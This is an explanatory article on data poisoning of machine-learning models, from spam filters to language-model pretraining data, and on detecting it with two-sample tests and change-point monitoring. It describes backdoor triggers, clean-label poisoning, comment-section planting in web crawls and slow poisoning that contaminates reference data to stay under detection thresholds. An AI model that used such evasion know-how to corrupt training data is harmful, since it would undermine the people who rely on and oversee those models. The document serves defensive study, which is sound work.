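# Detecting data poisoning from sudden changes in training data, and what slow or targeted poisoning hides

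## What data poisoning is and what a defender can see of it

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data. An attacker adds or alters examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), dates the first known poisoning attack, on a system that wrote detection rules for computer worms, to 2006. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008, and researchers have since poisoned malware detectors, image classifiers and language models.

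A model learns by adjusting its internal parameters until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Most commonly, each example pairs an input, such as an email, with a label, such as "spam". Many learning methods depend on the assumption that the training data and the data the model processes later come from the same distribution, meaning that inputs and labels occur in the same proportions in both. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) calls this the stationarity assumption. In practice, data sources change over time, so operators collect fresh examples and retrain the model. Each retraining gives outsiders another chance to get material into the training set.

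Suppose an email provider retrains its spam filter every week, after adding the messages that users have marked "spam" or "not spam" to the training set. Anyone can send mail to those users, and anyone who opens an account can file reports, and spammers do both. In *Attacks against machine learning*, an account from inside Google's anti-abuse work, Bursztein (2018) counted at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018 to skew Gmail's filter by reporting masses of spam as not spam.

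### Where outsiders can reach the data

Attackers have several openings besides user reports, and the widest is probably the web crawl. Developers of large language models train on text that automated programs (crawlers) copy from public pages, and strangers can write on many of those pages without owning them. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that feeds many training datasets, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They then replaced the real comments with planted text in stored copies of such pages and ran the copies through the extraction and filtering steps that model developers use. Extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages that still contained a planted comment passed the filters.

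Multiplying these gives about 0.13% of crawled pages. By comparison, Wikipedia supplies about half that share, 0.067%, of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training collection. The estimate assumes the attacker can post in every comment section, but sites differ in whom they allow to post, so the true figure for a given attacker is likely lower.

The same problem arises with sensors in a physical plant. NIST describes attack detectors for industrial control systems, which operators often retrain on data from live operation because the plant's signals drift. An attacker who imitates a corrupted sensor during retraining can train the detector to miss the real attack later. A dishonest hired labeller can also poison training data by controlling the labels, without touching the inputs.

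A buyer of a finished dataset inherits any changes made to it before the sale. If the dataset is a list of web links, the buyer is also exposed to later changes to the linked pages. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary of guidance from the US National Security Agency, lists the data supply chain as one of three main risks to AI data. The concern applies to carefully curated datasets as well as crowdsourced ones.

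### What attackers want, and how they go about it

Some attackers want general damage: a model so unreliable that its owner gives up on it. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, did this to SpamBayes, a widely used open-source filter. SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 (a sign of legitimate mail) and 1 (a sign of spam). Before some smoothing, the score is

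score = s / (s + h),

where s is the share of spam messages that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate messages that contain it. The filter combines the scores of the most telling words into a score for the whole message. The researchers sent spam stuffed with tens of thousands of ordinary words, which the filter duly learned to associate with spam.

A hypothetical example shows why so few messages are enough. In a training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, a rare word that appears in 20 legitimate messages and 2 spam messages has a score of 0.09. If attackers add 101 messages containing the word, about 1% of the total, it appears in 103 of 5,101 spam messages and its score rises to 0.83. If the attack messages also contain a common word, previously present in 2,000 legitimate and 500 spam messages, its score rises only from 0.20 to 0.23. But legitimate mail contains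 many rare words. In the experiment, attackers who controlled 1% of the training messages and took their vocabulary from Usenet discussion groups caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.

Targeted poisoning changes the model's behaviour on chosen inputs and leaves its other behaviour intact. Nelson and colleagues imagine a contractor who sends a customer spam containing rivals' names, products and employees, so that the customer's spam filter will hide the rivals' bids. They tested this on 20 target messages, using 300 attack messages against a 5,000-message inbox. An attacker who guessed only 30% of the words in the target message changed its classification in 60% of cases. The sample is small, but the attack relies on the same word-score arithmetic as before. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) calls such attacks particularly insidious because the system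 still works for most of its users.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. In the spam example, the trigger might be a meaningless string of characters that makes the filter accept any message. In the classic demonstration, which NIST dates to 2017, researchers put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to the class the researchers had chosen. The attacker has to influence both the training data and, later, the input. The model can appear to work normally until it receives an input containing the trigger.

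How much an attacker must disturb depends largely on the attack's aim. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) states that ruining a model's predictions overall requires substantial changes to the model, while a targeted attack needs less control over the training set and is easier to carry out.

The crudest method is to give examples false labels, as in the mass reports against Gmail. NIST notes that mislabelling alone may take a large percentage of poisoned examples to do general damage. An attacker can also add new examples, like the word-stuffed emails, which were correctly labelled "spam". In clean-label poisoning, every example carries a label that a human checker would accept. Barreno and colleagues describe a spammer who plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends harmless messages that read "Watch what you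 buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only counts words cannot tell the two apart. Users correctly mark the harmless messages "not spam", and after the next retraining the filter is more likely to let the pitch through.

### Distribution, examples and sources

The provider in the example can look at the week's reports in three ways, and an attack that is obvious in one may not show up in another.

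A defender can look at statistics for the whole dataset, such as the share of messages marked "not spam", the lengths of messages and how often each word occurs. The defender compares these figures with those for reference data, which is earlier data the defender trusts. This comparison can raise an alarm even if no single message looks odd. For example, it would raise one if ten thousand ordinary newsletters were all marked "not spam" in a week that normally brings two thousand.

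A defender can check whether each training example is strange, mislabelled or harmful to learn from. Nelson and colleagues tested for harm by training small filters with and without each message and counting the extra mistakes. The test caught all the word-stuffed emails and flagged no ordinary spam. It failed on the messages aimed at rival bids, because they were meant to make the filter misclassify a future email that was not in the test set. Checks on single examples can also discard good data. *Data Poisoning Detection*, a short guide from the Alan Turing Institute, warns that high false positive rates, the share of clean items wrongly flagged, can remove legitimate but unusual examples.

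A defender can also ignore the content and look at sources: who sent a message, which accounts reported it, and when those accounts were opened. If four hundred accounts created on the same afternoon all vouch for the same sender, that is suspicious almost regardless of how the messages are worded. Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples any one user can contribute, so that a small group cannot supply a large fraction of the training data. This limit works without anyone recognising a poisoned message, but it gives attackers a reason to acquire more accounts.

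### Why a hurried attack causes a sudden shift

Attackers often have a deadline. The spammer with the watches needs the filter to retrain on the harmless messages before the sales campaign begins, and Barreno and colleagues identify this as the main practical limitation of the attack. If the filter retrains once a week and the campaign starts on Monday, the obvious choice is to send all the messages now. An attacker who wants to cause general damage also has to send examples that differ from normal mail, because the filter would learn nothing new from examples just like the existing ones. Many unusual examples in one batch produce a sudden shift, which is a change in the make-up of the data that appears within one or a few collection rounds.

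The shift can be large even when few messages are poisoned. In the SpamBayes experiments, 204 word-stuffed emails made up 2% of the messages but contained six to seven times as many words as the whole original training set, so each was about 300 times as long as the average original message. A provider that tracked average message length would have seen it rise about sevenfold, while one that tracked only the number of messages would have seen a slight increase.

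Comparing new data with old in this way rests on two assumptions. One is that the poison is large enough to measure. Let ε be the poisoning rate, the share of the batch that is poisoned. Let p be the share of clean messages with some feature, such as a given word, and q the share of poisoned messages with it. If the clean part of the batch has not changed, the feature's share in the batch is

(1 − ε)p + εq,

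which differs from the clean share by ε(q − p). Since q − p cannot exceed 1, no such share can move by more than ε, whatever the attacker writes. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the ceiling is one percentage point.

Whether poisoned data is visible depends on the normal data it is compared with. If the 10,000 messages in the earlier arithmetic are one week's intake, the rare word goes from 22 messages to 123, where chance alone would typically move the count by about 5. The common word goes from 25.0% of messages to 25.7%, which could happen in an ordinary week. The attack is therefore obvious if the provider counts rare words, but close to invisible if it counts only common ones. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, only one message would be poisoned and neither count would reveal it, which is what attacks with very few examples rely on.

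The other assumption is that the reference data are clean. If they already contain a share ε₀ of the same poison, the measured difference shrinks to (ε − ε₀)(q − p). When the two shares are equal, the difference is zero and the comparison cannot detect the poison, however much there is. Slow poisoning, introduced in small steps over many retrainings, evades detection by contaminating the reference in this way.

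Even where both assumptions hold, a shift in the training data is a reason to investigate, not proof of poisoning. Spam changes every week without anyone attacking the training set, and an attacker who knows which quantities the provider tracks can avoid changing them. Nelson and colleagues thought an attacker could rework the emails from their own attack to get past checks on message length or word frequency.

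### An open attempt: Poison Fountain

Most attackers hide, but Poison Fountain, which came to public notice in January 2026, openly urges website owners to send AI companies' crawlers to a feed of corrupted text and code. Its declared aim is to damage the models that train on it. A source told The Register that the project's members work for major US AI companies, and Futurism repeated the claim. According to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*, the organisers were inspired by research on how practical poisoning is.

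In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on what the project has achieved. They collected 2,000 responses from the feed in August 2026, checked a sample of 322 by hand, and found at least one real defect in 68% of the sample, such as an invented fact, a misused programming interface or broken logic. They also ran the code through the published cleaning steps of StarCoder2, an open code model, and 93.6% of it passed, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Between 0.1% and 50.8% of the text passed, depending on which of three public pipelines they used, and the pipelines that rejected text did so because of its format, never because of its errors.

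Very little of the feed's material seems to have reached the public archives. In the six monthly Common Crawl collections from January to June 2026, Zhang and colleagues found 14 documents from the feed. All came from the developer's own address, and none came from the one independently run copy they checked. Commercial crawlers do not publish what they fetch, so AI companies may hold more, or may have blocked the address on the day of the announcement. The code result also depends on someone uploading the poisoned files to public repositories, because StarCoder2's data come from there. Zhang and colleagues trained no model on the material, so its effect on models is unmeasured, including whether it damages them as the organisers intend.

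Fourteen documents are far too few to shift the distribution of a web crawl, and the code looks normal when a pipeline inspects each file separately. The feed also generates new content for every request, so a list of known bad documents would not catch the next one. A defender can identify the feed by its address, which the developer has posted on Reddit.

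## Comparing a new batch of data with trusted data

Poison Fountain's developer publishes an address that a defender can block, but few attackers do. To look for other attacks, a defender can compare each new batch with reference data using a two-sample test, which is a statistical test of whether two sets of data could come from the same distribution. Engineers mostly use these tests to notice benign drift, a shift with an ordinary cause such as new users, seasons or sensors. A defender who suspects an attacker follows the same steps, which are to choose the reference data, decide what to measure, run a test and compare the result with a threshold.

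### Choosing the reference data

The email provider could compare this week's messages with a fixed reference set that its staff checked last year, or with a rolling reference made up of the previous ten weeks. *popmon*, a monitoring package from the bank ING, offers both options (Brugman, Sostak and colleagues, 2022). A fixed reference can reveal a gradual trend too small to notice from week to week, but it also raises alarms about harmless trends, such as prices rising with inflation. A rolling reference adapts to gradual trends, and slow poisoning exploits this.

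A fixed set is also safer because outsiders cannot add to it. But someone has to check it, so trusted sets are often small. *SCR* (2026), a method for finding backdoor examples in image datasets, assumes that the defender has a few clean labelled images but does not know whether an attack took place, what kind it was or how much poison it used. Other work on backdoors commonly makes the same assumption.

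A small reference set limits every comparison because its averages are uncertain. If 20% of the provider's mail is spam, the share in a random sample of 500 messages will typically miss the true figure by about 1.8 percentage points. A spam share two points higher in the new batch than in that sample would be weak evidence of a real change, even if the batch contained a million messages.

Both sets should also come from the same collection process. If the reference covers all users and the new batch covers only those who filed reports, the test will detect that difference and the defender will learn nothing about poisoning.

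### Choosing what to measure

A change in a simple count, such as the share of messages marked as spam, is easy to explain to whoever investigates it. Images and long texts are harder to compare. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, for example, consists of 3,072 numbers, none of which means much alone. Defenders therefore often pass each example through a trained neural network and compare the network's output scores, or its internal numerical description of the input (an embedding). According to *USAD* (2026), existing tests for images manipulated to fool a classifier use features from inside the classifier, typically from its next-to-last layer, rather than pixels.

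This choice can matter as much as the choice of test. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Turkish online retailer Trendyol and Istanbul Technical University, tested whether such manipulated images could be detected in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. With 1,000 images and raw pixels, a feature-by-feature test detected none of 15 cases and a joint test detected one. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) had applied the feature-by-feature test to a classifier's output scores and detected 83% of cases with the same number of images, across CIFAR-10 and a set of handwritten digits. The manipulation is meant to change the classifier's output, and it barely alters the overall statistics of the pixels.

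Comparing output scores can also miss shifts in the data. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) points out that embeddings can shift while the distribution of scores stays the same. Rabanser and colleagues note more generally that any compression maps many different inputs to the same output, so it is trivial to construct a shift that disappears in the compressed form. They thought this very unlikely to happen by accident, and they did not offer their method as a defence against worst-case attacks.

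Training data usually have labels, which a defender should test together with the inputs. Suppose half of all messages mention an invoice and half are spam, with no connection between the two. Attackers then get every message that mentions an invoice marked as spam and every other message marked as legitimate. Both shares are still one half, but a filter trained on the batch would block every message that mentions an invoice.

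Pullu and colleagues ran tests on 20 artificial data streams, in five families, where the inputs keep the same distribution and only the rule linking them to the labels changes. Testing one column at a time missed every change in two of the families, while tests that combined the columns detected the changes in all five. A precaution that takes less work is to compare new spam only with old spam, and new legitimate mail only with old legitimate mail. In the invoice example, this would show the share of spam that mentions an invoice jumping from 50% to 100%.

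### Four common tests

Each test reduces the difference between the two sets to one number, the test statistic. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. The defender picks a significance level, often 0.05, and treats any p-value below it as an alarm. A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference.

**Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS).** This is the usual choice for a single numerical feature, such as message length. For every value x, the defender computes the share of examples at or below x in the reference data, F_ref(x), and in the new batch, F_new(x). The statistic is the largest gap between them:

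D = max over x of |F_new(x) − F_ref(x)|.

If 60% of the reference messages have at most 100 words, but only 52% of the new ones do, D is at least 0.08. With 10,000 messages in each set, D exceeds about 0.019 by chance alone one time in twenty.

The KS test is weak at detecting a few extreme values. The word-stuffed emails in the SpamBayes attack raised the average length about sevenfold, but because they made up only 2% of messages, they could move D by at most 0.02, barely over that threshold. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, part of the documentation for a library that evaluates datasets, recommends the Anderson–Darling test in such cases because it gives more weight to the extremes. Both tests examine one feature at a time, so they don't detect changes in how features combine.

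**Chi-squared.** This test compares categories, such as labels. The defender counts the examples in each category in each dataset (O), works out the counts that would occur if both datasets had the same proportions (E), and adds up

X² = Σ (O − E)² / E.

Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 reference messages are spam and 2,240 of 10,000 new ones are. If the proportions were equal, each set would have 2,120 spam messages. X² is about 17.2, which exceeds the threshold of 3.84 at the 0.05 level. But if attackers get 300 spam messages marked as legitimate and 300 legitimate messages marked as spam, X² does not change, because the test depends only on the counts.

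**Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).** Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, developed this test for comparing many features jointly. It relies on a kernel, a function k that measures how similar two examples are. A common one is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical examples and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If x and x′ are random reference examples and y and y′ are random new ones, then

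MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where E stands for the average. If the two sets have the same distribution, examples resemble those in the other set as much as those in their own, and the terms cancel.

With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD between two distributions is zero only if they are identical, but a finite sample can be too small to reveal a difference. The defender also has to choose σ, which sets how far apart two examples must be to count as dissimilar, and a poor choice can hide a real shift. Some kernels are weaker. For example, a polynomial kernel of degree two cannot separate distributions with the same mean and variance. The standard calculation also takes a lot of computation because it compares every pair of examples, and 20,000 examples form about 200 million pairs, though faster approximations exist.

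A defender can also train a classifier to tell the new batch from the trusted data. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, label the trusted examples 0 and the new ones 1, shuffle them, train on one part and measure accuracy on the n held-out examples. If the distributions are the same, accuracy should be close to 50%, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of 1/(2√n), or half a percentage point for 10,000 held-out examples.

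The classifier may find a pattern that nobody thought to measure, and its most confident predictions show the defender which examples to inspect. But the examples used to train it can't be used in the test, and a classifier flexible enough to find complicated patterns needs more training data, which leaves less for testing. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) describes such tests as unsuitable for small datasets for this reason, and adds that they lose some statistical power by counting right and wrong predictions.

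### Setting the threshold

At a significance level of 0.05, one test a week on clean data will produce two or three false alarms a year. A provider that tests 200 features each week will get about ten false alarms a week. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, retell a story by the statistician John Tukey about a young psychologist who was proud of finding 11 significant results in 250 tests, fewer than the 12.5 expected by chance alone.

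The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 200 features, each test needs a p-value of 0.00025 or less, so a feature's average has to move by about 3.7 standard errors instead of 2. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in the batch at or below 5%, however the features relate to one another, but it makes each test less sensitive. DataEval also offers a milder correction, recommended for identifying which features moved, that limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the flagged features. Repeating the tests every week raises the chance of a false alarm again, so weekly checks need methods designed for monitoring over time.

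Defenders usually set the threshold for MMD with a permutation test. They pool the two sets, then split the pool at random hundreds of times, recomputing MMD for each split to see how large it gets by chance.

All these methods assume that two clean batches have exactly the same distribution. In practice they never do, so even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant once a batch is large enough. One of DataEval's tests deals with this by treating larger batches as if they had only 75 examples, so that only a shift of about 0.2 standard deviations raises an alarm. That may be sensible for ordinary drift, but it can let an attacker add a lot of poison undetected. If each poisoned example lies two standard deviations from the clean average, they would have to make up 10% of the batch to shift the average enough to raise an alarm. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical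 Significance?* (2025) proposes testing whether two datasets are close instead of identical, but this can also miss poison that keeps the difference within the tolerance.

It is better to measure how much clean batches normally vary. popmon takes each statistic, such as the average message length in a week, subtracts its average over the reference period and divides by its standard deviation over the same period. Brugman and colleagues warn that the results usually have more extreme values than a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. If the results were normally distributed, only about 0.3% of clean weeks would fall more than three standard deviations from the average. For other distributions, the share could be as high as about 11%.

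This approach needs many clean batches. Pullu and colleagues used 29 clean portions of Trendyol's data to set the threshold for one of their tests, aiming for a value that 99% of clean portions would stay below. One unusual portion, which spanned a change in daily traffic, largely determined that threshold, and they acknowledge that 29 portions are too few to guarantee a 1% false alarm rate. A provider that collects data weekly would need about two years to gather even a hundred batches.

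### How the tests perform in experiments

Most of the evidence comes from research on ordinary drift, so it shows how sensitive the tests are but not how well they work when someone is trying to evade them.

Rabanser and colleagues altered 10%, 50% or 100% of the test images in CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the set of handwritten digits. They added noise, rotated images or removed examples of one class, among other changes, and tried to detect each shift using 10 to 10,000 images. They compared raw pixels with several compressed representations. The best combination of representation and test was a KS test on each of the classifier's ten output scores, with a Bonferroni correction. To their surprise, testing features one at a time worked about as well as MMD. This table gives the percentage of shifts that the best combination detected.

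| Share of images altered | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| 50% | 53% | 72% | 85% |
| 100% | 64% | 84% | 86% |

Even 10% is a very high poisoning rate, given that 1% was enough to make SpamBayes misclassify a third of legitimate mail. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that checking individual examples may work better in such cases. Their classifier test needed more data than the others. It detected 21% of shifts with 100 images and 67% with 10,000.

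A test for differences between datasets also raised an alarm on MNIST's original split into training and test images, which researchers had assumed to be random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, and a KS test on them gave a p-value of about 3 in 10 billion. The difference did not harm the classifier, and it would have been wrong to treat that p-value as proof of tampering.

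Pullu and colleagues reproduced the main detection rates to within three to five percentage points on average. They then turned to a much larger dataset, a table of 137.5 million rows that feeds Trendyol's recommendation system, and divided it into 50 consecutive portions. The table has no natural labels, so they constructed some from product similarity scores. Starting 60% of the way through, they changed the labelling rule for some rows but left the inputs alone. This change is similar in form to an attack that falsifies labels.

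When the change flipped between 5% and 10% of all labels, a fast approximation of MMD detected 80.4% of the affected portions and falsely flagged 3.2% of the others. When it flipped between 0.29% and 0.57%, the test detected none in any of the four scenarios. Each scenario was run only once, with at most 21 affected portions, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

The KS test failed differently, raising an alarm on every portion, whether or not it contained flipped labels. Two columns of identification numbers always showed a gap of about 0.20 between the reference and the new data, which the researchers had sampled differently. The flipped labels produced a gap of only 0.06. Pullu and colleagues did not establish whether the sampling or the columns themselves caused the larger gap, but they recommend matching the samples or dropping such columns.

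### How the poisoning rate limits detection

With P for the distribution of clean examples, Q for that of poisoned ones and ε for the poisoning rate, the earlier formula for a single feature also describes the whole batch:

(1 − ε)P + εQ,

which differs from P by ε(Q − P). The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event, such as "the message mentions an invoice and is marked as spam". No gap between P and Q can exceed 1, so the batch differs from clean data by at most ε in total variation. The limit therefore covers every possible measurement, including combinations of features and learned representations.

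This limit applies to each test. The true KS gap cannot exceed ε, the poisoned fraction of the batch. The best possible classifier can tell the batch from clean data with an accuracy of at most 50% + ε/2. At a poisoning rate of 1%, that is 50.5%, one standard error above chance with 10,000 held-out examples. MMD² is proportional to ε², so at 1% it is one ten-thousandth of what it would be if the whole batch were poison.

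A better test can't avoid the problem either. Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, use the standard result that, for any test, the probability of a false alarm plus the probability of a miss is at least 1 minus the total variation distance between the two possible distributions of the whole sample. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch of 1,000 messages has at most a 10% chance of containing any poison, so this distance is at most 0.1. The two error probabilities then add up to at least 0.9, compared with 1 for flipping a coin without looking at the data.

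A simple formula estimates how much data a defender needs. Suppose the poisoned examples lie, on average, d standard deviations from the clean mean of some measurement. The batch mean then moves by εd standard deviations. Chance moves the mean of n examples by about 1/√n standard deviations, so the shift amounts to εd√n standard errors. Setting this equal to a threshold of z standard errors gives

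n ≈ (z / (εd))².

If a provider receives 10,000 labelled messages a week and 20% are normally spam, the standard error of that share is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 10,000), or 0.4 percentage points. If 3% of the messages are poisoned and all of those are labelled "spam", the share rises to 0.97 × 20% + 3% = 22.4%. This increase of 2.4 points is six standard errors, so it is easy to detect. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the share rises by 0.08 points, or 0.2 standard errors, which is too small to distinguish from random variation.

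In this example d is 2, because a single label has a standard deviation of 0.4 and the poisoned labels lie 0.8 above the mean. With a threshold of three standard errors, the provider needs 2,500 messages to detect a poisoning rate of 3%, 22,500 for 1% and 2.25 million for 0.1%. At 10,000 messages a week, collecting 2.25 million takes more than four years.

These numbers are too low for reliable detection. A shift exactly at the threshold goes undetected half the time, and detecting it 90% of the time takes roughly twice as many messages, or about 46,000 at a poisoning rate of 1%. If the reference set is no larger than the new batch, its sampling error doubles the requirement again. Ordinary variation from week to week matters even more. If the true spam share usually varies by about one point, the 2.4-point rise is only about 2.2 standard deviations from normal, and collecting more messages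 each week will not help much.

A plain count of labels might have caught the sudden version of Pullu and colleagues' low-rate scenario, which MMD missed across 11 columns, provided the share of positive labels was otherwise steady. The new rule should raise that share by about 0.6 points from a base of 22%. By the same formula, that is more than four standard errors against their reference of 100,000 rows.

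Averages are also a poor way to find a few examples that are individually unusual. Donoho and Jin studied this problem for measurements that follow a normal distribution. When fewer than about √n of n examples have shifted (100 in a batch of 10,000), the shift is too small to notice in a sum. Their alternative, higher criticism, gives each example its own p-value and checks whether too many of these are small:

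HC = max over α of √n × (share of p-values below α − α) / √(α(1 − α)).

Suppose ten messages in a batch of 10,000 each lie five standard deviations above the mean on some measurement. Together they raise the mean by only half a standard error, but ten values that high would be easy to detect, because under a normal distribution only about one clean batch in 350 would contain even one. Real features often have more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, so the defender has to learn from the reference data how common they are.

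Looking at extremes does not help with the spam labels, which can take only two values, or with poison whose measurements all fall within the normal range. Warren (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, proposes a test designed for poisoning, with a mathematical guarantee that covers attackers with limited computing power. Warren suspects that any such guarantee has to assume something about how poison affects the model. The inputs on which a poisoned model misbehaves could have zero probability under both the clean and the poisoned distributions, and the two distributions could then be identical.

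## Watching data over time and investigating an alarm

Repeating a two-sample test on every new batch soon produces false alarms. Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance* that 81 independent tests at the 0.05 level on unchanged data will produce at least one false alarm 98.4% of the time. When they simulated 81 tests that each reused all the earlier data, which made the results closely related, they still got a false alarm in 23% of runs.

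Testing each week separately also wastes information, because ten weeks in a row with a slightly high spam share are suspicious together even if no single week would raise an alarm. Change-point detection methods monitor a sequence of measurements and signal when its behaviour changes. Several come from factory quality control.

### Control charts, moving averages and CUSUM

These methods start by standardising each batch's measurement, as popmon does:

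z(t) = (x(t) − μ) / σ,

where x(t) is the measurement for batch t, and μ and σ are its average and standard deviation over the reference period. The simplest control chart, the Shewhart chart, plots z(t) and raises an alarm when it goes above 3 or below −3. It catches a jump of five standard deviations almost at once. But it has no memory, so a sustained shift of one standard deviation takes 44 batches to detect on average.

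A moving average over the last w batches reduces noise by a factor of √w. If a shift of δ standard deviations began m batches ago, and m is no larger than w, the average lies δm/√w standard errors from normal. With a limit of three standard errors and a shift of two standard deviations, and ignoring noise, a window of one batch never reaches the limit, a window of four reaches it after three batches, and a window of sixteen after six. The longest window is slower here than the window of four, but it can detect a sustained shift as small as 0.75 standard deviations, while the window of four needs 1.5.

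The defender could instead keep the one-batch window and lower its limit to two standard errors. About one clean batch in 22 would then cause a false alarm, compared with one in 370 at the original limit.

Batch size involves a similar trade-off, because larger batches make changes easier to detect but take longer to collect. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, compared sets of chest X-rays while raising the share of male patients in one set. With 500 images, the p-value never fell below 0.1. With 4,000, it fell below 0.05 at a 40% increase. A large radiology department might collect 4,000 X-rays in days, but a small one could need months.

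An exponentially weighted moving average avoids a sharp cut-off between batches that count and batches that don't:

A(t) = λz(t) + (1 − λ)A(t−1).

With λ = 0.2, the newest batch gets 20% of the weight, the one before it 16%, the one before that 12.8%, and so on. A larger λ makes the average react faster and vary more.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up deviations instead of averaging them:

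S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k), with an alarm when S exceeds h.

The sum starts at zero. Subtracting the allowance k for every batch tends to bring the sum back to zero when variation is ordinary, while a persistent rise makes it grow. Defenders usually set k to half the shift they want to detect quickly. A second sum, with −z(t) in place of z(t), detects falls.

If k = 0.5 and h = 5, and the measurement rises by two standard deviations and stays there, each batch adds 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 to the sum, ignoring noise. The sum goes 1.5, 3.0, 4.5, 6.0, passing 5 on the fourth batch. No single batch would have crossed the Shewhart chart's limit of 3.

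Noise makes the delay before an alarm vary, so this table gives the average delay in batches, as calculated in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook on quality control. The first row shows the average number of batches between false alarms.

| Sustained shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart chart | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) | Weighted average (λ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
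| None | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

CUSUM is much better than a Shewhart chart at detecting small shifts but slightly slower for large ones, so engineers often run both. With weekly batches, one false alarm every 465 batches means one about every nine years. But a provider that keeps a separate chart for each of 200 features should expect one every two or three weeks. By a standard approximation, raising h from 5 to about 8 would cut this to roughly one a year across all the charts, but a shift of two standard deviations would then take six batches to detect instead of four.

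These figures assume that the measurements follow a normal distribution, that each week's value is independent of the last, and that the defender knows μ and σ exactly. Email data violates the second assumption every December. A defender should therefore run the chart on past clean data and count the false alarms before relying on the table.

In the earlier spam example, a poisoning rate of 3% raised the weekly spam share by about 2.2 standard deviations, allowing for ordinary variation. Without noise, CUSUM would raise an alarm in the third week. At a rate of 1%, the rise is only 0.74 standard deviations, so the sum would grow by 0.24 a week and the alarm would come in the 21st week. A shift smaller than k adds nothing to the sum on average, so poisoning that starts small may go undetected at first.

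Ackerman and colleagues instead use the change-point model, which also estimates when the change happened. After each new measurement, it splits the whole history at every possible point, runs a two-sample test on the two parts and keeps the split with the largest difference. Because it makes so many comparisons, it needs a threshold that rises over time to keep the chance of a false alarm at each step constant. They applied it to an image classifier's confidence in its predictions, and note that it would probably miss any change in the data that didn't affect the classifier's performance.

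### What to do after an alarm

Health-care guidance stresses that monitoring must be linked to a declared response, according to *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a study of monitoring for chest X-ray models. When an alarm involves training data, the immediate response is to quarantine the suspect batch, stop automatic retraining and keep the last trusted model in use.

Last week's model may already be untrustworthy when an alarm comes. If CUSUM raises an alarm on the fourth batch of an attack, a filter that retrains weekly has already learned from the first three. The defender needs a saved model from before the shift began and should quarantine every batch collected since. The last batch at which the CUSUM sum was zero gives a rough estimate of when the shift began. In the textbook's worked example, the mean rises after the seventh measurement and the alarm comes at the twelfth,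 but the sum was last zero at the first. The estimate is therefore six measurements too early, which is safer for a quarantine than being too late.

A spam filter that keeps its old model while an alarm is investigated will soon miss new kinds of spam. Someone who can trigger alarms at will could use them to keep the filter out of date. The investigation therefore needs a deadline and someone responsible for it, and the provider may be able to keep training on data from sources that the alarm does not involve.

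Checking the pipeline first makes sense because it is quick. The investigator looks for software releases, changes of supplier, missing values, duplicated records and changed units around the time the shift began. If the pipeline looks sound, the investigator then breaks the shift down by source, time, label and labeller.

Suppose the spam share has risen from 20% to 22.4% in a batch of 10,000 messages. The investigator finds that 9,700 messages came through long-standing accounts, which marked 1,940 of them, or 20%, as spam. The other 300 came through accounts opened that month, which marked every message as spam, and these account for the entire rise. If the share had risen to about 22.4% among both old and new accounts, a real increase in spam would be more likely.

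Totals can also change because the mix of sources has changed. If the provider gains many users in a country where 40% of mail is spam, its overall spam share will rise even if the share within each country stays the same. The investigator should compare each source with its own history as well as with the total. With many sources, some will look unusual by chance, so the investigator should check a suspicious source against other evidence.

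Timing can narrow the search further. A jump in the same minute as a software release suggests a fault, and a burst of reports from many accounts within the same hour suggests coordination. If the shift is traced to one labeller's work, a second person can relabel a random sample of it without seeing the original labels.

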